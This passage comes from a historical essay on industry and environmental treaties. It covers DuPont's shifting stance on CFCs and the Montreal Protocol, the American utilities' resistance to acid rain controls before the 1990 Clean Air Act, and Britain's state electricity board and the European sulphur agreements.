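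Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone agreements, told Grist that DuPont and the other American firms "screamed bloody murder". They protested that they had never agreed to eliminate CFCs or even to cut them by 50 per cent, and that the alternatives were unproven. They felt the government was punishing them for accepting some regulation.

DuPont and the EPA largely agreed about the chemistry. CFCs last for decades, so if emissions stay constant, the amount in the air keeps rising until as much breaks down each year as people release. To stop the rise at once, emissions have to fall to the much smaller amount that is already breaking down, which is why the EPA spoke of an 85 per cent cut. DuPont replied that the models predicted no significant change in total ozone for several decades at current emissions, and it thought this was a reason to go slowly. Benedick, who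 was negotiating for deep cuts, described the models in nearly the same way, as predicting no global depletion at existing emissions for at least the next twenty years, but he thought this was a reason to act early.

DuPont also worried about its European competitors. Benedick recalls that European company executives often served on the European Community's official delegations, and that the Americans once found a Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. DuPont's support for the protocol depended on assurances from American officials that its terms would give European producers no advantage. The alternative was a stricter domestic law, which would have bound only American producers, as the spray-can ban had.

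On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which covered five CFCs and three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. The signatories agreed to freeze CFCs at 1986 levels by 1989 and cut them by 20 per cent by July 1993 (Kelly, *The obstacles to action*, 1994). The cut would reach 50 per cent by 1998, and halons would be frozen at 1986 levels in 1992 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). Governments left developing countries' use unregulated for the time being. They also left out HCFCs, related compounds that contain hydrogen and do less damage to ozone, so producers could still sell these as replacements.

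The protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it, and raised the possibility of banning trade in goods made with them. This made it harder for a company or a country to profit by refusing to join. Governments could also tighten the limits after reviews by expert panels.

DuPont supported the Montreal Protocol once governments had settled its terms. It still said publicly that the science justified a limit but not an immediate reduction.

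### Nine days in March 1988

On the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol, an American research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole. As it entered, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal concentration and ozone fell sharply, according to data published in C&EN (1988). The CFC producers' research panel had funded efforts to detect chlorine monoxide in the 1970s. Scientists announced preliminary results from the expedition about two weeks after the signing.

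In February 1988 three American senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, and in early March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused. Three weeks later, according to NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced that it would stop.

The Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA and four partner bodies had formed in October 1986, reported on 15 March 1988. Its more than 100 scientists had rechecked the ozone measurements taken from the ground and from satellites. They found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. They also attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs and halons. The models behind the Montreal Protocol had predicted neither loss, so they were probably underestimating future losses too. Scientists calculated that the Antarctic loss would be permanent if chlorine in the atmosphere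 merely stabilised. For the hole to close, chlorine would have to fall from three parts per billion to two, and the Protocol's 50 per cent cut in CFCs would not achieve that.

McFarland was the only panel member from industry. He and Steed advised the head of the Freon division that CFC production would have to be almost entirely eliminated, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out its CFCs completely. It later set the turn of the century as its target. By August two other American producers, Allied-Signal and Pennwalt, had also said that they would leave the business but had given no date, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

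DuPont had gone further than any law required. The rules the EPA proposed in December 1987 only matched the treaty's 50 per cent cut. Lee Thomas did not publicly call for governments to go beyond the protocol until September 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

### DuPont's explanation

DuPont said that it had followed the science. Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, wrote that the position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Heckert later said that DuPont had refused to act on speculation but had not hesitated once hard evidence appeared. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect during the week it was made.

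The timing supports this account. DuPont refused to stop at the start of March and agreed to stop at the end, and the panel's report was the most important event in between. The refusal need not count against the company either, because its 1975 pledge had depended on reputable evidence of harm. Before the panel reported, scientists had established only a seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, where almost no one lives. The panel's report added losses over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Parson (2003), in *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, likewise dates the first resolution of the two main questions, about Antarctica and about the rest of the world, to the year after the protocol.

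Bedsole's testimony is harder to accept in full. Maxwell and Briscoe write that DuPont knew the panel's findings would soon lead governments to speed up the phase-out. They add that Malloy, a vice-president for external affairs, warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not. He wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the public credit. Perhaps nobody calculated the profit and loss that week, but at least one executive was thinking about commercial advantage.

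### The market for substitutes

Maxwell and Briscoe, drawing on earlier work with Sanford Weiner of MIT, give more weight to profit. The two main CFCs had not been very profitable since the late 1970s, and DuPont had to give large customers substantial discounts. The replacements would be specialty chemicals, made in smaller quantities by the few companies that could afford the hundreds of millions of dollars needed for research and plants. DuPont expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs.

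In 1987, an expert team assembled by the EPA estimated that the replacements would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram, according to Andersen and colleagues. That puts production at roughly $4 to $9 a kilogram, while a price five to ten times that of CFCs would be roughly $6.50 to $17.50. The cost and price estimates come from different people and may not count the same costs, but together they imply a much higher profit margin than DuPont was earning on Freon.

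If governments made CFCs scarce everywhere, most buyers could absorb the higher price, because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that even a freeze would start the move away from CFCs, since customers in growing markets would not stay with a product whose supply might run out.

They also point to the threat of regulation at home. In 1986 Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry took decisive action. The NRDC's lawsuit against the EPA gave them reason to, even under President Reagan. An international treaty would at least be slower and would bind the Europeans too.

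Patent expiry is an implausible explanation for why DuPont wanted to be rid of CFCs, though some observers have suggested it. CFCs went on sale around 1930, so any patent on the basic compounds would have run out decades before 1986. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents played no part.

CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, bringing in 2.2 per cent of its revenue in 1986, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023), a study by Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics. A company with so little revenue at stake can give up a product much more easily than a company that depends on it, and has more to lose if the product damages its reputation.

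The profits were harder to earn than DuPont had hoped. Electronics manufacturers, who bought the most profitable of its remaining CFCs as a cleaning solvent, switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited HCFCs, with which DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 per cent of future demand. DuPont could not have foreseen these setbacks in 1986, so they do not rule out a commercial motive at that time.

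### The story of a secret breakthrough

In a stronger version of the commercial explanation, DuPont had secretly solved the problem of substitutes and then used the treaty to force its rivals out of CFCs. European producers suspected this at the time. Parson traces this claim's first appearance in print to a 1993 article in *International Environmental Affairs*. He charges that two researchers who had interviewed executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival, "uncritically repeated" what they were told. He did not name the researchers, but the description fits Maxwell and Weiner's article on Britain's response to ozone depletion.

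If Parson is right, this is weak evidence. ICI's executives had no access to DuPont's laboratories, and the story suited ICI, which had resisted the treaty, because it made an environmental agreement look like an American trade manoeuvre. The executives may still have believed it. Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 article does not depend on the story. They present the breakthrough as something European producers feared, and describe DuPont's own progress on substitutes as limited.

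According to Parson, DuPont reported in 1979 that alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much and take ten years of research. When the EPA asked in mid-1986 what DuPont knew, the company gave the same answer, because it had done no research since. Environmental advocates and EPA officials managed to present this as good news, saying that some of these chemicals could be made usable after several years' work and at a higher price. Parson argues that companies made the important advances from early 1988 onwards, because the treaty threatened their existing business.

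In September 1986 DuPont said that developing CFC substitutes would take five years. If Parson's paraphrase of the 1979 report is accurate, that was half the company's earlier estimate, and the change involved no new chemistry. DuPont did say that it had recently reviewed its earlier work. The simplest explanation is that the time needed had always depended on how much the company was willing to spend.

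Dugoua used patents to test the idea of a hidden breakthrough. She took the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted how many American patents mentioned them each year. Trade secrets were hard to keep, because producers had to test new chemicals with their customers and several firms were working on the same molecules. A company with a hidden invention would therefore have rushed to patent it as soon as the treaty made it valuable. Dugoua found few patents and no upward trend before 1987, then a gradual rise rather than a burst. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, the main candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators, rose from about one a year to about 30.

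To check whether patenting was rising generally, she compared the 14 substitute molecules with industrial pollutants unrelated to ozone. Relative to the pollutants, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 per cent after the treaty, or about 135 per cent under a more conservative method.

She also found some contrary evidence, as DuPont and Allied applied for some patents in the weeks after the signing that other inventors later cited heavily. DuPont had restarted its research in 1986, so it probably did have a head start on some technologies. Patent counts would also not reveal a single decisive invention among many minor ones. But a head start of about a year is much less than having a finished product.

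DuPont appears to have announced the phase-out before it had a finished replacement. Two days after the announcement, Steed told the Los Angeles Times that HFC-134a looked good but that there were no guarantees (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). A promising replacement for an electronics solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Safety tests on HFC-134a would take at least five years, and producers around the world had only recently agreed to pool their toxicity testing.

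Some of the disagreement over whether substitutes existed before the treaty comes from treating all substitutes alike. HCFC-22 was already in large-scale production in 1986, and by the spring of 1988 makers of foam food packaging were switching to a less harmful substitute that DuPont and Allied had recently begun selling. Refrigerators and car air conditioners had no comparable substitute. People who say that substitutes existed are right about some foams and most sprays, while Parson is right about the uses that mattered most for a complete phase-out.

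### How much DuPont spent

Falkner puts spending on substitute research at $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, which might seem to support the view that a breakthrough changed DuPont's position. He reports that DuPont then spent over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

None of the other main accounts gives a total for the 1970s. Maxwell and Briscoe mention the programme and Parson describes the work, but neither account includes a cost. Andersen and colleagues report that the producers' joint panel eventually spent at least $20 million, but that money funded outside research into the ozone question.

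The $70 million figure looks high compared with the other evidence. Spread over five years, it comes to $14 million a year, or about $28 million a year in 1989 dollars, since prices roughly doubled between the late 1970s and 1989. That is more than half of what DuPont spent annually at the height of the race for substitutes. Yet Parson describes the earlier work as checking possible ways to make the chemicals and taking preliminary measurements of their properties, and it produced few patents. The figure may include toxicity tests or work on spray-can propellants, or it may be stated in later prices. It is best treated as unconfirmed.

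DuPont concluded after spending the money that substitutes would be difficult and expensive, so the figure, even if right, does not show that the company had made a breakthrough.

### Which explanation fits the dates

The explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about when DuPont would move and how strict a limit it would accept.

| Explanation | When DuPont should move | What limit it should accept |
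|---|---|---|
| It followed the science | Soon after important new findings | As strict as the findings require |
| It wanted the market for substitutes | Once substitutes are ready or within reach | Deep, early, worldwide cuts |
| Evidence and the threat of regulation pushed it (Parson) | After alarming findings or a credible threat of rules, whether or not substitutes are ready | The mildest limit likely to head off something worse |

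The market explanation fits the timing worst. DuPont knew little more about substitutes in September 1986 than it had in 1980, so substitutes cannot explain why it changed its position that year. The Antarctic hole, the growth in production and the renewed pressure from the EPA were all new. When DuPont shifted again in March 1988, the main substitute for refrigeration had still not passed its safety tests, but the panel's report had come out nine days earlier.

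DuPont resisted a 50 per cent cut in 1987, although a company about to earn several times as much per kilogram from a replacement should have welcomed one. This also counts against the idea that it wanted the treaty mainly to sell substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe can answer that DuPont needed time to build plants and could not leave its customers with unusable equipment. That is a fair reply, but it means the commercial motive favoured going slowly, at least until the substitutes were ready. DuPont did become keener on speed as the substitutes came closer. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to bring forward the deadline, and the company moved its own end date for CFCs to 1996. Even then the commercial motive is hard to isolate, because scientists had just reported that ozone was disappearing faster than expected.

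DuPont's own explanation fits its position in March 1988 well. It also fits 1986 reasonably well, because models then showed that the danger came from growth in CFC emissions, which a cap would prevent. It fits 1987 less well, because science could not establish that 20 to 30 years was the right length for a transition. That was a judgement about cost, much of which DuPont stood to bear.

Parson's explanation fits the most dates, accounting for the mild offer in 1986, the protests in 1987 and the late arrival of the technology. It explains the phase-out less well, because that went further than any rule then in force or formally proposed in the United States. The threat that mattered in March 1988 was therefore regulation that DuPont expected because of what the scientists had found. Their report changed both the company's view of the danger and its forecast of what governments would do,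 so the influence of the evidence can't be separated from that of regulation at that point.

Commercial interest remains the best explanation for why DuPont favoured controls that were international, gradual and binding on its European rivals. It also helps to explain why management could decide within days to accept a phase-out. DuPont had resumed work on substitutes two years earlier and could see a market for them after a ban.

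## American electric utilities and acid rain, 1980 to 1991

American power stations released more than 17 million tons of sulphur dioxide in 1980, about 65 per cent of the national man-made total. Nearly all of it came from coal-fired plants, most of them in the Midwest, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Curbing Acid Rain* (1986). In August 1980 the American and Canadian governments signed a memorandum promising to negotiate a treaty on air pollution across their border, which was in effect a promise to limit what electric utilities could emit.

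Earlier laws had required little of the oldest plants. *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air* (McCauley, Barron and Coleman, 2008) explains that the Clean Air Act of 1970 dealt with pollution near its source, and many utilities complied by building tall chimneys that spread sulphur dioxide over a wider area. In 1977 Congress required every new plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from flue gas, and this gave utilities a reason to keep their old plants running. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected plants built before the first federal limits of 1971 to produce over 90 per cent of the utilities' sulphur dioxide in 1995, so any useful treaty had to cover them.

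The joint work groups that prepared the treaty could not agree on how many lakes were at risk, and the talks broke down in 1982. By then Ronald Reagan was president, and his officials preferred to call their meetings with the Canadians "discussions" or "consultations" rather than "negotiations" (Di Gregorio, 2024, *The American Presidency's Discretionary Power in the Adoption of Bilateral and Multilateral Environmental Agreements*).

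### Asking for more facts

On 3 February 1982 the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of the investor-owned utilities, ran an advertisement in the *Washington Post* suggesting that the causes of acid rain were still unclear and that legislators needed more facts before they could act sensibly. Readers could send for a free booklet by Alan Katzenstein. In 1987 Katzenstein wrote a similar booklet for the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette companies' lobby, in which he asked how convincing the evidence was that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer, according to bleu255's web page *1982 Edison Electric Institute advertisement Washington Post*. Robert Hockett had made a similar move, from sugar to tobacco, in the 1950s.

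The institute had some room for doubt in early 1982. The American and Canadian governments' own experts still disagreed about how much damage acid rain had done to lakes, and the National Research Council did not publish its main report on acid rain until June 1983. The council concluded that 90 to 95 per cent of acid rain in North America came from human sources, and that cutting sulphur dioxide would cut acid rain in proportion. But in early 1982 the governments' experts already agreed that airborne sulphur had acidified some lakes, so the institute's doubt about the cause was much broader than their doubt about the extent of the damage.

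The utilities also paid for research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which they had founded in 1972. *Acid Rain Research* (1983), a special issue of EPRI Journal, described EPRI's acid rain programme as the largest privately funded one in the world. EPRI planned to spend $175 million on it over five years. The work was serious and included a large field study of how sulphur pollutants behave in the air over the eastern states. The special issue accepted that "some link clearly exists" between emissions and what falls to the ground. It appeared 21 months after the advertisement, so this concession does not prove that the Edison Electric Institute knew better in 1982.

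The National Research Council had found no strong sign of nonlinearity, meaning that a 50 per cent cut in sulphur emissions east of the Mississippi should yield close to a 50 per cent cut in sulphate deposited there. EPRI then made the narrower argument that this finding did not show which chimneys had acidified which lakes. It asked whether halving emissions from Midwestern plants could "guarantee" less acid rain in the Adirondack Mountains of New York, and answered that no one could say.

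That was true, and it mattered to a government that wanted to save money by cleaning up only the plants responsible, but much less to one prepared to cut emissions across the whole region. Hardly any environmental law could meet the standard of a "guarantee" either.

EPRI promised answers to the main questions by 1988. Meanwhile Richard Balzhiser, its senior vice-president for research, recommended adding lime to acid lakes, which Sweden had tried with good results. He also recommended developing cleaner ways to burn coal instead of fitting costly equipment to "middle-aged boilers", and expected the new technologies to reach the market in the mid-to-late 1990s. Following this advice would have meant waiting five years for the research results and perhaps another ten for the cleaner plants.

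### The letter to 600,000 people

In 1986 Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain sent more than 600,000 Americans a letter warning that the acid rain bill before Congress would cost industry and utilities about $110 billion and raise electricity rates by 30 per cent. Global Energy Monitor's *Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain* dates the group from 1983 to 1991 and lists funders including the coal companies Peabody and Consolidation Coal, the utilities Ohio Edison, Indianapolis Power and Light and the Southern Company, and the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid. SourceWatch's *Citizens for the Sensible Control of Acid Rain* calls it a front group, and the label fits, since coal and electricity companies funded a group that presented itself as a citizens' organisation. The *Washington Post* covered the campaign that September under the headline "Industry's Covert War On an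 Acid Rain Bill".

The bill was almost certainly H.R. 4567, which Gerry Sikorski, a Democrat from Minnesota, had introduced in the House. It required a cut of about ten million tons of sulphur dioxide a year within a decade. According to Sports Illustrated's *Playing Games with Acid Rain* (1987), it had 171 cosponsors. The Congressional Budget Office published its own estimates in June 1986, so the two sets of figures can be compared with each other and with the cost of the eventual law.

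| Who estimated | What they priced | Cost | Rise in electricity rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain, 1986 | The acid rain bill | $110 billion | 30 per cent |
| Congressional Budget Office, 1986 | H.R. 4567 | $25.9 billion to $34.9 billion for 1986 to 2015 | At most 6 per cent on the national average |
| Congressional Budget Office, 1986 | S. 2203, a stricter Senate bill | $93.6 billion for 1986 to 2015 | At most 6 per cent on the national average |
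| Industry forecast before the 1990 law | The 1990 law | Up to $4.5 billion a year for utilities | |
| Economists, after the event | The 1990 law | Under $1 billion a year in 1995 and 1996; about $3 billion a year in full force | |

The group may have reached $110 billion honestly, by adding up each year's costs without discounting them. The CBO gave present values, which count a dollar spent in 2010 as worth much less than a dollar spent in 1986. Undiscounted, $110 billion over thirty years is about $3.7 billion a year, not far above the $3.2 billion that the CBO gave as the minimum annual cost of a 60 per cent cut. If the group meant a present value, its figure was three to four times the CBO's for the same bill.

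The letter's figure of 30 per cent is much harder to defend. The CBO found that average national rates would rise by no more than 6 per cent under any of the options it studied, including the Senate bill. It warned that some states, mainly in the Midwest and Appalachia, could see much larger increases. But Sikorski's bill limited the rise in residential rates to 10 per cent, a third of the letter's figure, whichever method a state chose, as the Sierra Club's magazine noted in *Acid rain wars* (1986).

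Companies kept forecasting high costs until Congress voted. The Environmental Defense Fund, which helped design the 1990 law and so has an interest in its success, has collected some of these forecasts. American Electric Power, a large Midwestern utility, warned of "the potential destruction of the Midwest economy". The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, predicted a cost of $104 billion a year, but that figure was for all the amendments to the Clean Air Act, which also covered cars and toxic chemicals.

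The utilities' forecast of up to $4.5 billion a year was too high, but not wildly so. In 2000 prices it was nearly $6 billion, about twice the later estimate of $3 billion for the full programme. The impartial CBO's forecast of $3.2 billion, or about $5 billion in 2000 prices, was also too high. Few people foresaw how cheaply railways would carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest. The average American price of electricity fell in the 1990s after adjusting for inflation, but not because of the law.

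The group used both figures to argue about cost, not to dispute the science of acid rain. McCauley and colleagues write that high-sulphur coal producers and utilities persuaded Midwestern members of Congress from both parties that further controls would ruin their industries, so the cost argument seems to have won more votes there than disputing the chemistry did. The White House was more receptive than Congress to doubts about the science.

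### The Nierenberg panel

In 1982 the White House science office asked William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, to lead a panel reviewing the work of the joint American and Canadian groups. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*, the 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, Nierenberg chose most of the members. They included Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover the threat to ozone, and Gene Likens, a leading researcher on acid rain. The White House chose one member directly, the physicist S. Fred Singer.

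The panel released its first conclusions in June 1983. It wrote that "steps should be taken now which will result in meaningful reductions" in sulphur emissions, starting with the cheapest. It warned that the damage might become irreversible if governments waited for definite knowledge. Nierenberg worried about the microorganisms in the soil and told reporters that "you're not going to sit around and wait 20 years". *An Acid Reign*, a 1984 opinion article by Oran in Harvard's student newspaper, quotes both statements.

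The final report came out in 1984, and people still dispute what happened between the interim and final versions. Oreskes and Conway (2010), in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports*, a letter to *Nature*, maintain that Nierenberg worked with the White House science office to weaken the final report. They cite White House documents and Nierenberg's own papers, and say that other panel members were concerned when they found out. Kastens (2011), who studied at Scripps while Nierenberg was its director, summarises the charge in *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*. It is that he softened the message of the executive summary after the panel had approved it, without the members' knowledge. Singer added an appendix arguing that scientists did not know enough to justify controls.

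In a comment under Kastens's article, a writer who is evidently Nierenberg's son rejects this account. He says that the call for immediate cuts had been public for a year, that the final report repeated it unequivocally, and that Nierenberg had defended it in the press even though Reagan's White House had appointed him. He concedes that the production of the summary was a "mess".

The family is right that the panel's recommendation survived, and Oreskes and Conway's own account supports this. In extracts from their book reproduced by Sceptic Watch (2012), they write that the panel found acid rain serious enough to warrant action, and that Singer's appendix departed from the executive summary. The complaint about procedure still stands, because a chairman who rewrites an approved summary without telling his colleagues has done something wrong even if the main finding is unchanged. A softer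 summary also mattered because busy officials often read nothing else.

Oreskes and Conway blame the changes on the White House and Nierenberg's own politics, not on the electricity companies. They say he acted from a Cold War suspicion of environmental regulation, not for money. The utilities benefited from the changes, but that does not mean they asked for them.

### Ten years of research

Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program in 1980, before Reagan's election, and gave it ten years to find the causes and effects of acid rain. Reagan raised its budget from a planned $27.6 million in fiscal year 1984 to $55.5 million in 1985. He also used research as a reason to put off controls. In a January 1985 letter, he told Canadian Prime Minister Brian Mulroney that the United States was spending more on research but would not cut emissions without better evidence, according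 to Di Gregorio.

The argument that the programme was a delay rests largely on how the administration treated people who had already reached a conclusion. When the National Research Council and Nierenberg's panel both reported in June 1983, William Ruckelshaus, the new head of the EPA, promised action by August. He proposed a cut of 3.4 million tons, at a cost of $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion, but a Cabinet council vetoed his proposals twice. David Stockman, the budget director, complained that the plan would cost "$5000 a fish". He was objecting to the cost, which more research on lakes would not have reduced.

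In January 1984 Reagan wrote in his diary that he was still not convinced that pollution caused acid rain, although the National Research Council had already concluded that it did. In 1986 special envoys from the United States and Canada recommended a $5 billion programme of cleaner coal technology, and Reagan promised only to consider it carefully, according to Time's *Acid Rain Calling for a $5 Billion Remedy*. When US federal scientists issued an interim assessment in September 1987, Canadian officials called it "voodoo science".

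There is a serious case that the scientific uncertainty was real. *An Analysis Of Issues Concerning "Acid Rain"* (1984), a literature review by the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress and not the president, concluded that science alone could not settle whether to act at once or wait. It found thorough proof of damage only for some lakes and rivers in three areas, and losses of fish in the United States only in the Adirondacks. Predictions ranged from no further harm to much wider harm. But the review also noted that thousands of lakes in Norway had lost some or all of their fish.

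The programme's scientists then found less damage than many people had feared. Kulp, a geochemist who had directed the programme, reported in *Acid Rain* (1990) that the worst suspicions about crops, forests and health had not held up. Edward Krug, a soil scientist who worked on it, told audiences that acid rain was a nuisance and not a catastrophe, and Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) complained that Congress had ignored the findings. By contrast, Johnson's *Confronting Acid Rain* presented the federal investigation as a model of how scientists and officials can produce good rules together.

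Krug's judgement was mostly about lakes and trees. In 1986 the CBO had noted that some researchers thought sulphur pollution harmed people with heart or lung disease, though there was much disagreement. Studies after 1990 found that the law's largest benefit was to human health, because sulphate forms fine particles that people breathe in. The auditors had found no direct effect of acid deposition on health, but they were looking mainly at acid in water and soil. Congress would have learned little about the health benefits by waiting for a complete account of the lakes.

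The research was worth doing, but the Reagan administration delayed controls by making it a condition for acting. That condition suited the utilities, whose researchers had offered answers by 1988, and protected them until Reagan left office.

### Coal against coal

Most members of the House did not sponsor Sikorski's bill, and John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who chaired the committee in charge of it, blocked acid rain bills. Members had introduced more than 70 of them by 1989, and none had passed.

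The regions disagreed because their coal differed in sulphur content. Illinois, Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania produced mostly high-sulphur coal, while Wyoming, Montana and Colorado had plenty of cheap low-sulphur coal. A utility that had to cut sulphur could fit a scrubber and keep burning local coal, or it could buy low-sulphur coal from elsewhere, which usually cost less. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that if utilities could choose freely, a ten-million-ton cut would cost $360 a ton and eliminate about 21,900 mining jobs in the four high-sulphur states by 1995. Rules to protect those states' coal would save about 9,000 of the jobs but raise the cost to $528 a ton.

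Producers of high-sulphur coal said that switching to other coal would eliminate more than 40,000 mining jobs, nearly twice the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. The CBO also expected other coalfields to gain about as many jobs as these four states would lose.

Oran reported in 1984 that the National Coal Association and the Edison Electric Institute jointly opposed new laws in public but disagreed in private over how to cut emissions. Eastern coal producers hinted that they would accept a law if it forced utilities to install scrubbers. Producers of low-sulphur coal had formed their own group, the Alliance for Clean Energy, to promote their fuel as the way to cut emissions. They would gain customers from a sulphur limit, much as DuPont hoped to gain from selling CFC substitutes.

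There is much less evidence that utilities broke with their industry. Utilities that burned low-sulfur coal or ran plants under California's strict standards had little to lose from a national limit. But the bill that Sikorski and Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, introduced in 1983 would have taxed electricity across the country to pay for scrubbers in the Midwest. Utilities with low emissions would have helped pay to clean up their dirtier rivals, so they had a reason to stay in the opposition. No large coal-burning utility seems to have publicly supported a binding limit while its industry still opposed one, as DuPont did in 1986.

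### The law of 1990

While Reagan was president, an acid rain bill would probably have needed a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Sikorski called him "the most powerful American opponent of acid rain controls", and the history of the 1980s supports that description. George H. W. Bush, who succeeded Reagan in January 1989, wanted a clean air law.

Bush also had a plan, emissions trading. It came from Project 88, a set of environmental proposals that Senators John Heinz, a Republican from Pennsylvania, and Tim Wirth, a Democrat from Colorado, had commissioned in 1988 with help from the Environmental Defense Fund. Congress would cap total sulphur dioxide emissions and issue permits, each allowing a plant to emit one ton. If one plant could remove a ton for $200 and another for $700, the first could remove an extra ton and sell its spare permit to the second for $400. The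 first would make $200, the second would save $300, and total emissions would stay the same. Utilities could choose between low-sulphur coal, scrubbers and permits, and regulators would only have to measure what came out of the chimneys.

Emissions trading appealed to Republicans who disliked detailed regulation, and Wirth said it let people move away from positions they had held for years. Cheaper compliance alone would probably not have been enough. Congress had already rejected both national taxes to spread the cost and a cap on household rates, and trading did not help Midwestern miners, because utilities could still buy coal elsewhere. The president's desire for a law mattered more, and trading gave him a version his own party could support.

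Congress had also changed. The Democratic leader in the Senate until 1989 was Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, who had objected that Canada was asking Americans to sacrifice millions of livelihoods for Canada's environment. His successor, George Mitchell, came from Maine, which received the pollution, and had sponsored control bills himself. Mitchell had offered compromises in 1988, but the Los Angeles Times' *No Magic in Acid Rain* reported that bills stalled because the White House and Dingell saw no urgency. Under Mitchell, the Senate took up the bill in early 1990 and rejected by one vote Byrd's proposal to compensate miners who lost their jobs. Dingell kept his committee, but he was now negotiating over a bill the president wanted.

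Bush signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990. They required annual sulfur dioxide emissions to fall about ten million tons below the 1980 level, with limits on the largest and dirtiest power plants starting in 1995 and on almost all plants in 2000. Little of this change can be traced to new science. Scientists had supplied the main reasons for acting by 1983, and later federal findings were, if anything, more reassuring.

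### The agreement with Canada

Bush and Mulroney signed the Air Quality Agreement in Ottawa on 13 March 1991, nearly eleven years after the memorandum. Alm (1999), in *Scientists, Politics, and Environmental Policymaking*, describes the process as long and often acrimonious, within and between the two countries. The American commitment on sulphur repeated the cuts Congress had just passed, so it added no cost for American utilities. Canada accepted a permanent national cap of its own.

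In 1980 the American and Canadian governments planned to agree on a treaty first and then pass laws to carry it out. The United States instead passed its law first, which gave the utilities more power over the treaty than they had over any negotiation with Canada. As long as the utilities and their allies could stop a domestic law in Dingell's committee, the American government had no cuts to offer Canada. Mulroney made acid rain the leading issue between the two countries, but Reagan never agreed to a target.

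## Britain's state electricity board and the European sulphur agreements, 1979 to 1988

American utilities held off a treaty with Canada by blocking a law in Congress. In Britain the main polluter, the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), was a state-owned monopoly. It generated the public electricity supply of England and Wales, mostly from coal bought from another state body, the National Coal Board. In 1980 it released about 55 per cent of the country's 4.7 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. Its chairman could write to the prime minister, so it had little need for newspaper advertisements or front groups.

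After the London smog of 1952, Britain built its new power stations in the countryside with tall chimneys, which diluted the fumes before they reached the ground. The alternative was flue gas desulphurisation (FGD), the process that American scrubbers use. British engineers had fitted it at Battersea power station in London in 1933, but once they had tall chimneys, they installed no more FGD for over 30 years (Longhurst, Heath and Gibbs, 1995, *Acid dispersion abatement*).

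Much of the sulphur came down abroad. *The Large Combustion Plant Directive* (Ramus, 1991) reports estimates that about 70 per cent of Britain's sulphur dioxide left the country in the early 1980s. Norway emitted 150,000 tonnes a year and received 590,000 tonnes from other countries. By 1983 Norwegians and Swedes were blaming the CEGB's power stations for much of the acid in their southern lakes.

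The weak point in their case was that most of the acid would still have reached Norway if Britain alone had cut its emissions. British officials later put Britain's share of the sulphur falling on Norway at 12 to 13 per cent, which was more than Poland's or East Germany's. Every other exporter of sulphur could make the same argument, so Norway needed an agreement that covered all of them.

### Geneva, Helsinki and Brussels

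In the late 1970s the Scandinavian governments, with Soviet support, proposed a United Nations treaty to reduce the pollution. Rothschild (2019), in *Poisonous Skies*, a history of acid rain based on archives in eight countries, writes that Britain, France and West Germany rallied the rest of the European Community against it, arguing that research on the damage did not yet justify the cost. American diplomats brokered a compromise because they feared that failure to reach an agreement would weaken them in talks with the Soviet Union on nuclear security and human rights. The Geneva convention of 1979 obliged its members to draw up policies against air pollution and to keep studying it, but set no numerical targets or deadlines.

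Rothschild blames the weakness of the convention on the coal industry's efforts to discredit the research. She also shows that scientists from the CEGB and American fuel companies had been coordinating their work on acid rain since the 1970s. But the three governments had their own reasons to avoid the expense, and because the British government owned the industry, it is hard to separate the industry's influence from the government's interest.

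In June 1983 the convention's executive body called for a 30 per cent cut in sulphur dioxide from 1980 levels by 1993. Twelve countries had joined this "30 per cent club" by May 1984, and in July 1985 its members made the pledge binding in the Helsinki Protocol. Britain was the only one of the Community's four largest emitters to stay out. When an MP asked in April 1986 whether the government would now sign, the environment minister William Waldegrave replied "No", according to Hansard (1986), the official record of Parliament.

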